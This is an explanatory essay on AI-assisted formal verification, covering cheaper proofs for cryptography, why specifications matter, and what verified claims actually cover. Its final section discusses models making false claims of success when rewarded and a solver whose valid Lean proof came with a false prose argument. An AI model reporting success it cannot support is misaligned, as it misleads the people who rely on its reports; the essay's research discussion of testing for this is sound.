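Supporters of formal verification expect AI to make strong guarantees affordable. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code, because the checker would reject any invalid proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that developers could then prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix them one by one.

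Proofs have already become much cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500. Similar work had taken three specialists five months.

Cryptography suits this approach because experts have often published an exact description of what the code should compute. Apple has proved that its implementations of two quantum-resistant algorithms match the US government standards FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that AI agents write proofs for the company's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal versions of the standards and the main properties.

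Most software has no such standard. Cade Metz of The New York Times notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Models can draft specifications too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn in the Inc. Russia report that this may give developers a false sense of security. If one model writes both the program and the specification, the same misreading of the task may appear in both, and the proof will then succeed.

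Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that gives some idea of how much the specification matters. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in open-source software, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The table shows how many bugs the two most successful methods found when the researchers told the model the rule and when they didn't.

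| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |

The model found almost every bug when it had the rule, but missed about half or more without it. These were informal arguments, not machine-checked proofs, but a formal proof depends on the rule even more because the checker can't detect that a rule is missing.

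The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so a growing share of the remaining effort goes into deciding what to prove. Strong assurance is realistic for encryption and memory safety, where the requirements are general or already written down. Nobody has a comparable specification for an AI assistant that must give sound advice, so a proof that its software never crashes would provide little evidence about whether its advice is safe.

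Users also need to know exactly what a proof covers. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) recommends that developers state which properties they have verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. Bhargavan had begun revising his company's documentation to do this. The same issue arose with SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its developers had announced a project to verify all of its core components. After a bug was discovered, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the verification had established strong properties for certain parts of the system.

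### Does training on exact checks make models more honest elsewhere?

A model rewarded only for valid proofs gains nothing by bluffing in a proof. It might learn to claim only what it can support, either as a general habit or only when its work will be checked.

The main studies that trained models on Lean's verdicts did not test whether the trained model made fewer false claims on tasks without a checker. The AlphaProof and GAR studies counted solved problems, JURY-RL measured accuracy on benchmarks, and LeanPRM measured how well a verifier finds errors in proofs that other models wrote.

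Results from LeanPRM and GAR bear indirectly on the question. LeanPRM's verifier became better at judging prose, so skills learned from formal labels can carry over to ordinary language. But a model that can recognise an error may still make false claims when they earn reward. The GAR solver's response about primitive roots combined a false argument in prose with a valid Lean proof, which shows that a model can pass the exact check while its unchecked reasoning is wrong. The false argument was probably a mistake and not an attempt to deceive.

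A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from a learned verifier. Researchers could then give both copies tasks outside mathematics, some of them impossible, and count how often each falsely claimed success.
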